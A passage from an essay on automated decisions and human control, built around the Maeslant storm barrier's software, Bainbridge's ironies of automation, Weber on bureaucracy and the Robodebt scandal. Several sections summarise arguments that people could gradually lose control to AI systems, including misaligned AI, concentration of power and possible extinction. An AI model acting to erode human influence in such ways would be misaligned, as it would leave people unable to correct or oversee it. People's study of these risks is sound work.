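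The norm for failed closures changed from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 because the barrier could not meet the original one. A 2003 study put the chance of a failed closure at about 1 in 10, Mooyaart reports, partly because the designers had underestimated software failures and partly because they had assumed a better safety organisation than Rijkswaterstaat had set up. Rijkswaterstaat then examined how a norm of 1 in 100 would affect the land behind the barrier. The water levels that the dykes must withstand would rise by up to about 20 centimetres between the sea and Rotterdam, according to *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, and Mooyaart reports that 6 to 12 kilometres of dyke would have to be raised as a result. Rijkswaterstaat accepted the looser norm. To meet it, the agency introduced risk-based maintenance and made repairs by people during a closure a formal part of the procedure, although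 the designers had removed people in order to meet the original norm.

These calculations favour the human decider because they assume that human errors are independent of other failures and leave out stress. But a storm that cuts the power or the telephone lines also makes it harder to think clearly, and if stress made errors ten times as common, a human decider would use up the whole failure probability allowed by today's norm. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025) criticises the official analysis of the barrier for similarly treating most failures as independent and ignoring the storm's severity. A severe storm may help in one respect, because a forecast far above the limit is hard to misread.

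A human decision also depends on people getting there. For smaller flood defences, van Bree and Casteleijn (2017), in *Kwantificering scoretabellen niet sluiten*, combine four ways in which a closure can fail:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>alarm</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>mobilisation</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>operation</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>technical</sub>).

Mobilisation fails if the staff or their equipment do not arrive in time. An automatic closure at the Maeslant barrier does not need anyone to arrive, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 understates the computer's advantage on a night when fallen trees and floods block the roads. But the calculation is for one person working alone. A second official who caught nine errors out of ten would cut the rate to 1 in 10,000, the level the builders required of BOS in 1999.

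Human error is currently a modest reason to prefer the computer, though it may become as strong a reason as it once was. Mooyaart calculates that a sea-level rise of about 25 centimetres could make it economically worthwhile to tighten the norm more than tenfold. At 1 in 1,000, a human decider's errors would again use up the whole allowance for failure. Even as a modest reason, human error supports the view that people are in control, since they chose an instrument they expected to carry out their decision more reliably than they could themselves.

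### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it before anyone had defined it closely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a definition meant for civilian machines as well. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. This does not require a will outside cause and effect, so the argument avoids the choice Samuel offered between magic and illusion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines, and set two conditions.

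**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would have done if the reasons or the facts had been different. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

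**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of a responsible choice at the moment of the crash but is to blame for choosing to drink before driving.

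The barrier does well on tracking. If the forecast for Storm Pia had been half a metre lower, BOS would have left the channel open. When people lowered the closing level in 2007, BOS applied the new one. BOS also responds to the height of the water at Rotterdam and Dordrecht, which is very close to what people fear, and not to an incidental sign of it, as an image classifier does when it identifies a wolf by the snow behind it. The team on duty need not agree with the decision, because the relevant reasons can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers.

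An automatic barrier responds less well to reasons that its closing rule leaves out. If a ferry lost power between the gates just before a closure, everyone on the bank would see a strong reason to wait, but the closing rule is based only on water levels. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, so the barrier as a whole could still respond to that reason, but only if the team noticed the ferry and stopped the gates.

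Under the tracing condition, the people who approved the closing level and the rules for applying it are like the driver who takes the first drink, except that they chose carefully and for good reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, and Rijkswaterstaat likewise cannot blame BOS for a flood. But the condition requires people to understand the system as well as approve it. Many of the people who designed BOS in the 1990s will have left or retired, so tracing holds only if others have taken over their knowledge.

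The theory also counts against trying to return control to people by having an official confirm each closure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being present, or even pressing the button, is enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control over what happens. Similarly, an official who always confirmed what BOS proposed would add hardly any control and could delay the closure.

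Meaningful human control does not make a system good. If a government set the closing level at 4 metres to please the port, the barrier could meet both conditions and the city could still flood.

### Storms that nobody foresaw

The main objection to this case is that no one can write a rule that covers every storm. Something has to determine how the rule applies to the wind, tide and river on a given night. If a computer does that, it exercises the judgement that matters, and the people who wrote the rule control only the cases they thought of.

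The builders of BOS knew that if the specification was incomplete, the software might behave unexpectedly in situations nobody had considered. Chaudron and colleagues list this among the project's main risks. In their experience, designers were most likely to overlook what should happen after an error.

A defender can reply that the rule depends on the height of the water at two cities, not on the kind of storm. A rule that listed dangerous wind directions would fail when the wind came from somewhere else. But every storm, however unusual, produces some water height at those cities, so the designers did not have to imagine each storm as long as their model could forecast the water it would bring.

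They also provided for complications that do change what the barrier should do. Waasdorp describes two ways of closing, depending on the flow of the Rhine at the German border. When the flow is below 6,000 cubic metres a second, the barrier can close once the sea has risen to 2 metres above NAP. When the flow is higher, the barrier closes at slack water, as the tide turns. In some storms the gates have to float up partway through to release river water, then sink again. BOS also has a rule for when the port does not answer a message. In all these cases people made the judgement years before the storm, with time to calculate and consult each other.

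That leaves the borderline cases, in which a few centimetres in the computer's forecast determine whether the barrier closes. Storm Pia was one of them. No person chose between 2.99 and 3.01 metres, so here BOS comes closest to exercising judgement of its own. But if people have set the closing level well, these are also the cases where its choice matters least, because the level lies near the point where the expected cost of closing equals the expected cost of staying open. A mistake in either direction then adds little to the expected cost. Mooyaart explains that the level is also below the height at which the dykes would fail, to allow for forecasting errors, river water and local wind.

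This reply is convincing for storms but less so for breakdowns, which the designers seem to have foreseen less well. Waasdorp searched for events that the official analysis of the barrier had left out and examined three closely, including the possibility that human repairs are less reliable than the analysis assumes. Together, these three could raise the estimated chance of a failed closure tenfold or reduce it by up to half.

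The reply also assumes that people will still want the barrier to do what its designers intended. People could close the Eastern Scheldt barrier against rain because the decision there was theirs. If a similar need arose at the Maeslant barrier, BOS would leave the gates open, and the team would have to recognise the need and close them by hand.

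## The case that control passes to the machine

The team at the Maeslant barrier has the authority to close the gates by hand. To use it well, they have to notice in time that BOS is wrong, know what it should have done, and have enough practice to do the job themselves. People who think that control passes to the machine argue that automation weakens these abilities while leaving the authority in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which people across a whole society keep their formal authority but lose their actual influence and any realistic means of getting it back.

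Control can pass to a machine that wants nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI systems that exercise power over people, systems that undermine people's power to get what they want, and systems that play the main part in determining what happens. A flood barrier resembles only the third kind, and on a very small scale. Samuel's reply to Wiener, that a machine has no will of its own, therefore does not answer this case.

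### Finding out too late

Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would do so only after it had finished its task. A driver whose brakes work perfectly may still hit a wall if he sees it too late. Wiener also compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no information about the position of the limbs, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to people who don't know they need to press it.

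Speed is most dangerous when someone has given the machine the wrong purpose. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener retells, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the aim they actually want.

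BOS acts slowly enough for people to object. During Storm Pia, about 19 hours passed between its call to the team and the moment the gates departed. Even someone who ignored BOS and waited for the government forecasters' final figure would have had about ten hours. People can also reverse an unnecessary closure by floating the gates again, although they cannot reverse a flood. They have less time to respond to a mechanical fault than to question a decision to close. If a gate began to tilt while sinking, an engineer might have only minutes to find the cause among thousands of measurements.

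The purpose people gave BOS is also close to what they want, since its rule is based on the water level in the cities it protects. The brewer in Vlaardingen whose cellar gets wet when the water is well below the closing level may disagree, but people chose that level knowing that some quays would flood.

Another of Wiener's examples fits the barrier better. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that production should have stopped. This can happen even if nothing in the factory works faster than a person, because the problem is how slowly the owner finds out. Wiener thought such problems would arise when people and machines worked on different time scales, whichever was slower.

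Experience with the barrier accumulates slowly, because the normal closing rule has produced one closure in about 29 years. Suppose that BOS's model predicts water levels 20 centimetres too low, but only in a rare kind of storm. Engineers could compare its forecasts with measured levels at every ordinary high tide and find nothing wrong. Decades might pass before such a storm exposed the mistake, and the same storm might flood the city.

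### Changing the aim to suit the system

People can also lose control of a system by gradually changing what they ask of it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that in large technical systems, people often adjust their ends to fit the available means. He called this "reverse adaptation". It reverses the usual picture of tools, in which someone has an aim, chooses a suitable tool and judges the result by the original aim.

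One of his examples is the computer-marked test. American schools wanted educated pupils, but the tests measured only what pupils could show by marking squares in pencil in a four-hour examination. Many pupils spent much of their last year of school practising for these tests. Because the tests did not require writing, schools had less reason to teach it, and people began to worry that pupils were losing the skill.

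Winner's explanation starts with the size of modern systems, in which many parts depend on one another. The managers of each part need to know that the others will deliver, so they plan ahead and try to control whatever they depend on. A government or public that can freely change the system's purpose adds to their uncertainty. Managers may therefore try to influence their regulators, or look for a new mission when the old one is complete, as NASA did after the moon landings. Winner noted that power companies were spending millions on advertisements for appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

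He used "system" to mean the people as well as the equipment, so the equipment need not have intentions. He accepted that "in principle man is always at the control panel", but thought that this principle had less and less substance. He also said that not every large system behaves in these ways.

The change in the barrier's reliability norm looks like reverse adaptation. When the barrier could not meet the original norm, Rijkswaterstaat accepted one ten times looser. Rijkswaterstaat also lowered the closing level for the 2007 season because the barrier had never closed in a storm, not because Rotterdam had become easier to flood. The port stops for more than 15 hours on the day of the annual test. In each case people changed what they asked for, or what they put up with, to suit the barrier.

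But people often revise an aim when they learn what achieving it would take, and this need not mean that they have lost control of it. Rijkswaterstaat worked out what the weaker norm would mean for the dykes behind the barrier before accepting it. Norms can also become stricter, as in 2025, when the government made the norm for the Hollandsche IJssel barrier more than seven times as strict. Some of the behaviour that Winner described, such as using advertising to increase demand, is impossible here because advertising cannot make storm surges more frequent.

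Reverse adaptation also has little to do with who decides to close the gates. A human-operated barrier would still need tests, and might still fail to meet its norm. Winner wrote that he voted for the whole network of his electricity company every time he switched on his typewriter. Similarly, anyone who builds a house six metres below sea level adds to the need for dykes, pumps and barriers, whether or not a computer runs any of them.

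### The hardest work and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who remain in the control room after automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers may automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they still leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

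Once a system is automated, the operator's remaining job is usually to watch it and take over when it goes wrong. By then the process is probably behaving strangely, so controlling it takes more skill than usual. The operator is likely to have less skill, though, because physical skills fade without use and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

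Watching an automatic system is hard, partly because people's attention fades when little happens. A plant installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so the person watching cannot check every step as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the designers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how the person watching could use that same judgement to know when to reject the computer's decisions.

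She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. In a later reassessment, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits her paper with predicting problems that have since led to accidents.

The argument about practice is very strong at the Maeslant barrier. If storm closures come at random and once in ten years on average, the chance that a team member sees none in *T* years of service is

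e<sup>−*T*/10</sup>.

A team member who serves five years has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing a successful storm closure, and one who serves ten years has a 37 per cent chance. Failures should be far rarer. If BOS just meets the 1999 requirement of one failure in 10,000 closures, it will fail to order a needed storm closure about once in 100,000 years. No member of the team is likely ever to meet anyone who has taken over from BOS in such a case.

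The monthly tests and the annual closure help people stay familiar with the gates and procedures. But a closure on a calm Saturday in September gives little practice in judging whether BOS is wrong about a storm. Simulations can give more, although Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

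Her point about leftover tasks also applies here. When Rijkswaterstaat brought people back to make repairs during a closure, it gave them the job the designers had not managed to automate, finding and fixing an unexpected fault at night in a storm.

Whether the team can check BOS depends on the size of the error. During Pia, the government's forecast was exactly at the closing level and BOS's must have been slightly above it. A team member comparing the two could not have known which to accept, because the gap was much smaller than the normal error of either. But if BOS had forecast 2 metres and the forecasters 3.5, the team could have seen that something was wrong. The team can therefore catch large errors, which are the most likely to flood the city.

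Bainbridge also asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working. BOS alerts the people who are supposed to check it, so if its forecast for a storm is far too low, it may not alert them. The government's separate forecasts provide a second warning, as long as somebody compares them with the BOS forecast and acts.

Her argument about sudden takeovers fits less well. People who take over suddenly do not know what the process has been doing, and she noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. During Pia the team was in place about 17 hours before the gates moved. Her paper ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A team with most of a day can read the manual, telephone the engineers and argue about the forecast. That makes up for some of the missing practice, but it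 does not help much if a pump fails when the gates are already sinking.

### Institutions that need fewer people

Wiener and Bainbridge wrote about people who work with a machine. A more recent paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), concerns everyone else. It examines what could happen to economies, cultures and states as AI takes over more human work and thinking.

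People influence these institutions openly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to run. A government that needs workers to tax, clerks to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it has a reason to keep enough of them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work and produces the revenue, that reason weakens, even if nobody changes the constitution. The government then has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, because it depends less on the labor and taxes they could withhold.

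When people lose control in one area, they may lose it in another. For example, a company that earns more by replacing its staff with AI can spend some of that money on lobbying for rules that favour replacement. As AI produces more of a society's culture, that culture may also come to portray human decisions as slow and outdated.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose their influence in this way without a sudden takeover and without any AI system seeking power. They argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the loss, that it could be permanent, and that it could plausibly end in human extinction. They do not claim that the loss is inevitable. They suggest ways to slow or avert it, such as measuring how much influence people still have, but write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

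The argument hardly applies to one flood barrier. Nearly twenty people worked at the Maeslant barrier in 2007, and the residents of Rotterdam never owed their influence over the government to the chance that those workers might refuse to work. The Dutch state still needs the labour and taxes of the more than 1.5 million people whom the barrier protects. A similar loss does occur on a small scale. Outsiders can make a request to an official who is deciding a case, as a water board did at the Eastern Scheldt barrier in 1998, but they cannot make one to BOS, although they can still telephone the team. The argument becomes serious when a state replaces human work nearly everywhere, and the barrier is not evidence of what would happen then.

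### What critics have answered

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay posted online, is one of the more detailed replies to this case. It argues that the convincing scenarios in which people gradually lose power either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what people want from it, or end with power in the hands of a few people. If AI does all the work, its earnings go to its owners, and governments can tax them. The leaders of the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

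Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so people would rely more on the state just as it needed them less. They also doubt that formal power always brings real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends the money. Critics answer that English kings lost their power in open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and had him executed, and another fled the country. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that rulers can lose power without a fight.

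The two sides also disagree about whether better advice would help people cooperate. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors argues that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve problems of cooperation in people's favour, but is uncertain about this. The co-author imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also compete to make binding threats first, or the governments with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated deal for fear of being outwitted. Nobody has good evidence yet on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at the same time.

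*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when humans and AI would keep benefiting from each other. In the model, institutions that protect people last only while the penalty they can impose on the AI remains large compared with what the AI can produce. As AI becomes more productive, the same penalty matters less. If AI remains a tool, the model applies instead to the people who control it, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them. This resembles the concentration of power that critics of Kulveit's argument consider more likely.

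Some critics reject the assumption that people would do little to stop control from passing to machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it. He expects resistance, political conflict and reversals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly suggests that people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerged.

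The barrier's history offers some support for this. Rijkswaterstaat changed how it maintained the barrier after the poor reliability was discovered, and the minister dropped the plan for new control software after outside reviewers objected. But these corrections depended on people who knew enough about the barrier to find the faults. They are less reassuring if Bainbridge is right that people lose such knowledge when they no longer do the work.

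The online essay also questions whether handing decisions to a machine is bad. It argues that well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control over what happens by making better decisions than they would. The barrier's builders chose a computer for much the same reason. The argument depends on the machine continuing to do what people want, so it makes checking the machine more important.

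### Why a dyke is different

The Dutch have depended on dykes for about a thousand years, and nobody thinks the dykes are in control. If depending on a dyke is harmless, it is unclear why depending on an automatic barrier should mean losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports part of this objection, stating that neither dependence nor temporary delegation is enough for permanent disempowerment. People must also have lost every realistic way of restoring their influence.

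The usual reply is that a dyke makes no decisions. Wiener drew a similar line between nineteenth-century machines, which supplied only power, and later ones that could do some thinking and communicating. A dyke does embody its builders' decision about which floods to hold back, but during a storm it works without any judgement of how high the water is. At the Maeslant barrier, a program has to predict the water level hours in advance, and its prediction can be too high or too low even when every gate and pump works perfectly. The automatic backup at the Eastern Scheldt barrier is an intermediate case, because it acts on water levels that instruments have already measured.

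This reply shows that people who rely on the Maeslant barrier rely on BOS's decisions as well as on the barrier itself. It doesn't show that they have lost control of those decisions, which depends on whether they could take them back. In principle Rijkswaterstaat could let officials decide, as they do at the Hollandsche IJssel barrier, and if the earlier estimate of human error is right, the barrier would fail only slightly more often. But the officials would need to learn to forecast the water, time the closure and recognise a bad prediction. With about one storm closure in ten years, they would have to learn most of this from simulations, and BOS would have to keep making the decisions until they were ready.

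## The case that bureaucracy was already a machine

At the Hollandsche IJssel barrier, Rijkswaterstaat employees still decide when to close the gates, but they work from a forecast, a closing level and a procedure. If one of them fell ill, the agency would expect a replacement to reach the same decision. This suggests a third view of automation, in which a public body that hands a decision to software is automating something its staff already did by following rules. On this view, it is misleading to ask whether control has passed from people to machines, because the staff were not free to decide as they liked.

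### Weber's human machine

The sociologist Max Weber described this kind of office in his essay "Bureaucracy", which *The Anthropology of the State* reprints. A law or regulation gives each office a fixed area of responsibility. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and the public can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials have specialist training, earn a salary and work from written files. They follow general rules, which anyone with the training can learn. An agency with power over a matter is supposed to regulate it in general terms, not issue a separate command for each case.

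Weber contrasted these officials with the lords of earlier societies, who granted favours out of sympathy or gratitude. He wrote that bureaucracy comes closer to perfection the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work. This makes their decisions calculable, so that someone who knows the rules and the facts can predict them.

Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine because of how well it performed. In a speech in Vienna, *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"* (1909), he said its technical superiority was as clear as that of machine tools over manual work. *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, another translation from the same debate, includes his remark that no machinery in the world works as precisely or as cheaply as "this human machine". He thought bureaucracy had spread because it worked better than anything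 before it. Many later writers, however, quote him only in part and treat his model as shorthand for a rigid, old-fashioned hierarchy, according to the encyclopedia article *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021).

In one of his first examples, Weber traced the bureaucracy of ancient Egypt to the need to regulate water for the whole country from the top. Rijkswaterstaat, which dates from 1798, had been doing similar work for two centuries before BOS closed a barrier. Much of Weber's description of bureaucracy also fits BOS, which has a fixed task, sends commands to the control systems below it and applies one general rule regardless of who lives behind the dykes.

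Weber also anticipated several worries about automation. He called the individual official a small cog in a mechanism that only the people at the top can start or stop. If the mechanism stops, the public cannot easily replace it, because nobody outside it has the training. The politicians in charge are amateurs facing experts, who tend to keep their knowledge secret. An occupying army can use a conquered country's bureaucracy by changing only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned as chancellor of Germany, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on without him.

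But Weber denied that being indispensable gives anyone power. If it did, slaves would have held power wherever an economy depended on their labour. He thought the question of whether officials were gaining power over their masters was open and had to be settled country by country. Likewise, Rotterdam's dependence on BOS does not by itself show that control has passed to the system.

In 1918 Weber compared bureaucracy, which he called a living machine, with the lifeless machines of the factory. McCarty (2006), in *the machine metaphor*, reproduces the passage from an article by the sociologist Alan Scott. Weber wrote that a factory machine is "congealed spirit", because people have put their thinking into it, and it then determines how other people spend their working day. A bureaucracy is congealed spirit too, but its parts are trained people who obey orders. Weber feared that the two together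 were leading to a future servitude, to which people would helplessly submit if efficient administration became the only value that counted.

The third view can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. If offices were already machines, automating them may change little. But if Weber was right to fear those offices, people had begun to lose control long before computers existed. No software was involved when Johan van Veen's superiors ignored his warnings about the dykes before the flood of 1953.

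### States as artificial agents

In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) draws the more worrying conclusion that people handed over control of much of their lives long ago, and that AI systems are arriving in a world artificial agents already dominate. He argues that these agents are modern states and corporations, powerful artificial versions of ourselves that people have been building since the seventeenth century. They made people richer, safer and longer-lived, but they also brought world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

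The idea of the state as a machine is older than Weber. Thomas Hobbes described the state in 1651 as an artificial man. Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0*, a review of the book, quotes Runciman on Hobbes's word for it, "automaton", which meant something that moves mechanically. Runciman adds that modern states can be copied. Denmark and South Korea both prosper under a similar kind of state despite having little else in common, which suggests to him that the design works regardless of the people and places involved.

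He thinks states and corporations are still partly human because they consist of people, but he worries that they could lose that human element entirely if states combined their power with that of computers. This is close to the argument about gradual disempowerment. It weakens the claim that software changes nothing, because it treats the people inside an institution as the main limit on what the institution can do.

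The economist Dan Davies is more interested in who takes the blame. Davies (2024), in *The unaccountability machine*, revives the management theorist Stafford Beer's argument from the 1950s that organisations are artificial intelligences, which can make decisions that none of their members intended. Davies calls one cause of this an "accountability sink". According to Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), this is a system that delegates decisions to a complicated rule book or standard procedure, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. Davies also proposes a law, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people can answer for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

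*Accountability sinks*, by 250bpm, describes a case at Schiphol Airport that involved no software. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived on a flight from Beijing without the right import papers. The airline could not send them on to the customer in Athens, and nobody was able to correct the error and send them back. Airport staff put all 440 into an industrial shredder. The staff at the shredder could see what was wrong with the decision but had no authority to change it.

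### From the counter to the code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* is the best-known account of what happens when such an office installs computers. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied large Dutch agencies that decide thousands of individual cases, with student grants as their main example.

For much of the twentieth century, an official decided each application. The law left officials a great deal of discretion, and they often knew the applicants. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study. Bovens and Zouridis call officials with this kind of power "street-level bureaucrats", a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky.

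The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored data and printed letters. But a computer can print a standard letter only if decisions fall into standard categories, so officials had to collect standard information and assess cases in a standard way. By the early 1980s they were mostly pressing a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A law of 1986 set out the assessment in such detail that the new agency needed hardly any officials to assess cases. Staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the case only if the student objected.

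After a reorganisation that began around 1996, even the typists started to disappear, because students entered the information themselves and the computer fetched the rest from the tax office and the municipalities. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy.

| Stage | What officials do | What the computer does | Who has the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street level | Judge each applicant | At most keeps records | The official on the case |
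| Screen level | Enter data, or accept a proposed decision | Assesses the case | Officials a little, designers increasingly |
| System level | Maintain the system and handle complaints | Decides routine cases | Software designers and legal staff |

Speeding fines changed in a similar way, but more abruptly. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could consider why the driver had been speeding. Under a system introduced in 1990, a camera records the number plate and a computer sends a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this. At first, the collection agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

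People still exercised discretion in both cases, because someone had to turn the law into decision trees and define its vague terms. A court later rejected the way the designers of the student-grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. An official who misread the rules would have affected only the students whose cases they handled, but the designers' interpretation applied to every student.

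This history supports only part of the third view. The grants office of the 1950s was not much like a machine. It gradually became one, partly because automating one step with a computer forced officials to standardise the steps before it. Most of the change had already happened by the time the office reached its last stage before the computer took over, when people were pressing a button. Someone who looked at the office only then might have concluded that little was about to change.

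Bovens and Zouridis see some benefits in the change, since a computer cannot look out of the window to see who has come by car. They cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when software fully supported them, while most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much. But they worry that discretion passed to designers without open debate. They propose that parliaments review how software translates the law, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let people raise circumstances the program leaves out.

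BOS contains choices of this kind. For example, it may start closing the channel even if the port has not confirmed its message. This rule reads like a technical detail, and residents who follow the debate about the closing level may never hear of it.

### Rules that need someone to apply them

Even a strict bureaucracy does not work quite like a machine, as Scott argued in the article that McCarty discusses. He relied on the philosopher Peter Winch's point that knowing a rule is different from knowing when to apply it, and that no further rule can settle when to apply it, because someone would have to know when to apply that one too. People in an office judge when a rule applies as they go along, often without noticing, while programmers have to decide in advance.

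Weber noted that lawyers of his time angrily rejected the picture of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom. He accepted that some laws require judges to consider the individual case, but he thought that even an official with wide discretion has to justify a decision by a rule or a purpose, and that others can debate the reasons. An official can grant an exception and explain why, whereas a program can print the rule it applied but can grant only the exceptions that somebody has written into it.

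Officials also differ from one another. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, rely here on political theorist Bernardo Zacka's study of officials who deal directly with the public. One official may be strict and another lenient, and they correct and complement each other. Some question an instruction or report wrongdoing to outsiders. Schmitz and Bryson think this variety helps keep a state stable, and that widespread use of the same AI systems could reduce it. More powerful software would not solve this problem, because the value of the variety does not depend on how much information officials can process.

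However, officials have strong reasons not to use this freedom to refuse. They agree to carry out lawful orders they dislike in exchange for a secure job and little personal blame. Weber's ideal official carries out an order as if it matched his own convictions. The possibility of refusal distinguishes an office from a program, but how much protection it gives depends on how often officials refuse and whether anyone listens.

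Software also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose that 100 officials each decide 1,000 cases a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of misreading a new rule. On average, two of them will misread it, and 2,000 people will receive wrong decisions. If one program decides all 100,000 cases and has the same 2 per cent chance of containing the mistake, the average is still 2,000, but there is a 2 per cent chance that every decision will be wrong and a 98 per cent chance that none will be.

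When 100 officials decide cases, two neighbours in the same position may get different answers and ask why. If a program decides them all and is wrong, both neighbours get the same wrong answer, and comparing their letters won't reveal the mistake. However, correcting the program once fixes every future decision. Officials can also all make the same mistake if their superiors send them the same bad instruction.

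### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined a bad instruction with software that could apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 to 2019, it sought to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they had declared. In July 2023, a royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

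Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for the year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. This works for someone with a steady wage. It fails for someone who earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then claims benefits for the other half. That person's annual earnings are A$20,800, which averages out at A$800 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the calculation gives a debt of

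0.5 × (800 − 100) × 13 = A$4,550.

The person truthfully declared no earnings while on benefits, and owes nothing.

The software compared the two sets of records, sent letters asking people to explain the difference, and used averages to calculate a debt for many who did not reply or could not find old payslips. All of this followed from decisions people had made. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging was inconsistent with social security law, but the officials who took the plan forward did not act on the warning. The department also stopped asking employers for the missing payslips, which left former claimants to disprove the debt. For the first year, before the online system arrived, staff did the averaging by hand.

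Some people inside the system objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 about what was going wrong. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have led to a public ruling, but it did not appeal and kept using averaging for everyone else.

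In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Much of that scale was due to the software. Before automation, the department looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but by early 2017 it was starting about 20,000 reviews a week. At the old rate it would have needed more than twenty years to reach 433,000 people, and a court might well have stopped it before then.

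The office made the error, and the software applied it to many more people. The third view is right that replacing the computer with obedient clerks would not have made the debts lawful. But it leaves out that clerks had checked each case by hand, and that their slowness limited how many people a bad policy could harm before somebody stopped it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the bureaucracy did more of the damage than the software. The tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the administration demanded the entire allowance back. For example, parents who received €9,000 towards childcare costing €10,000, but could prove they had paid only €500 of their €1,000 share, would owe the full €9,000. A proportionate reading of the rules would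 have reduced the allowance by 5 per cent, so they would have owed €450.

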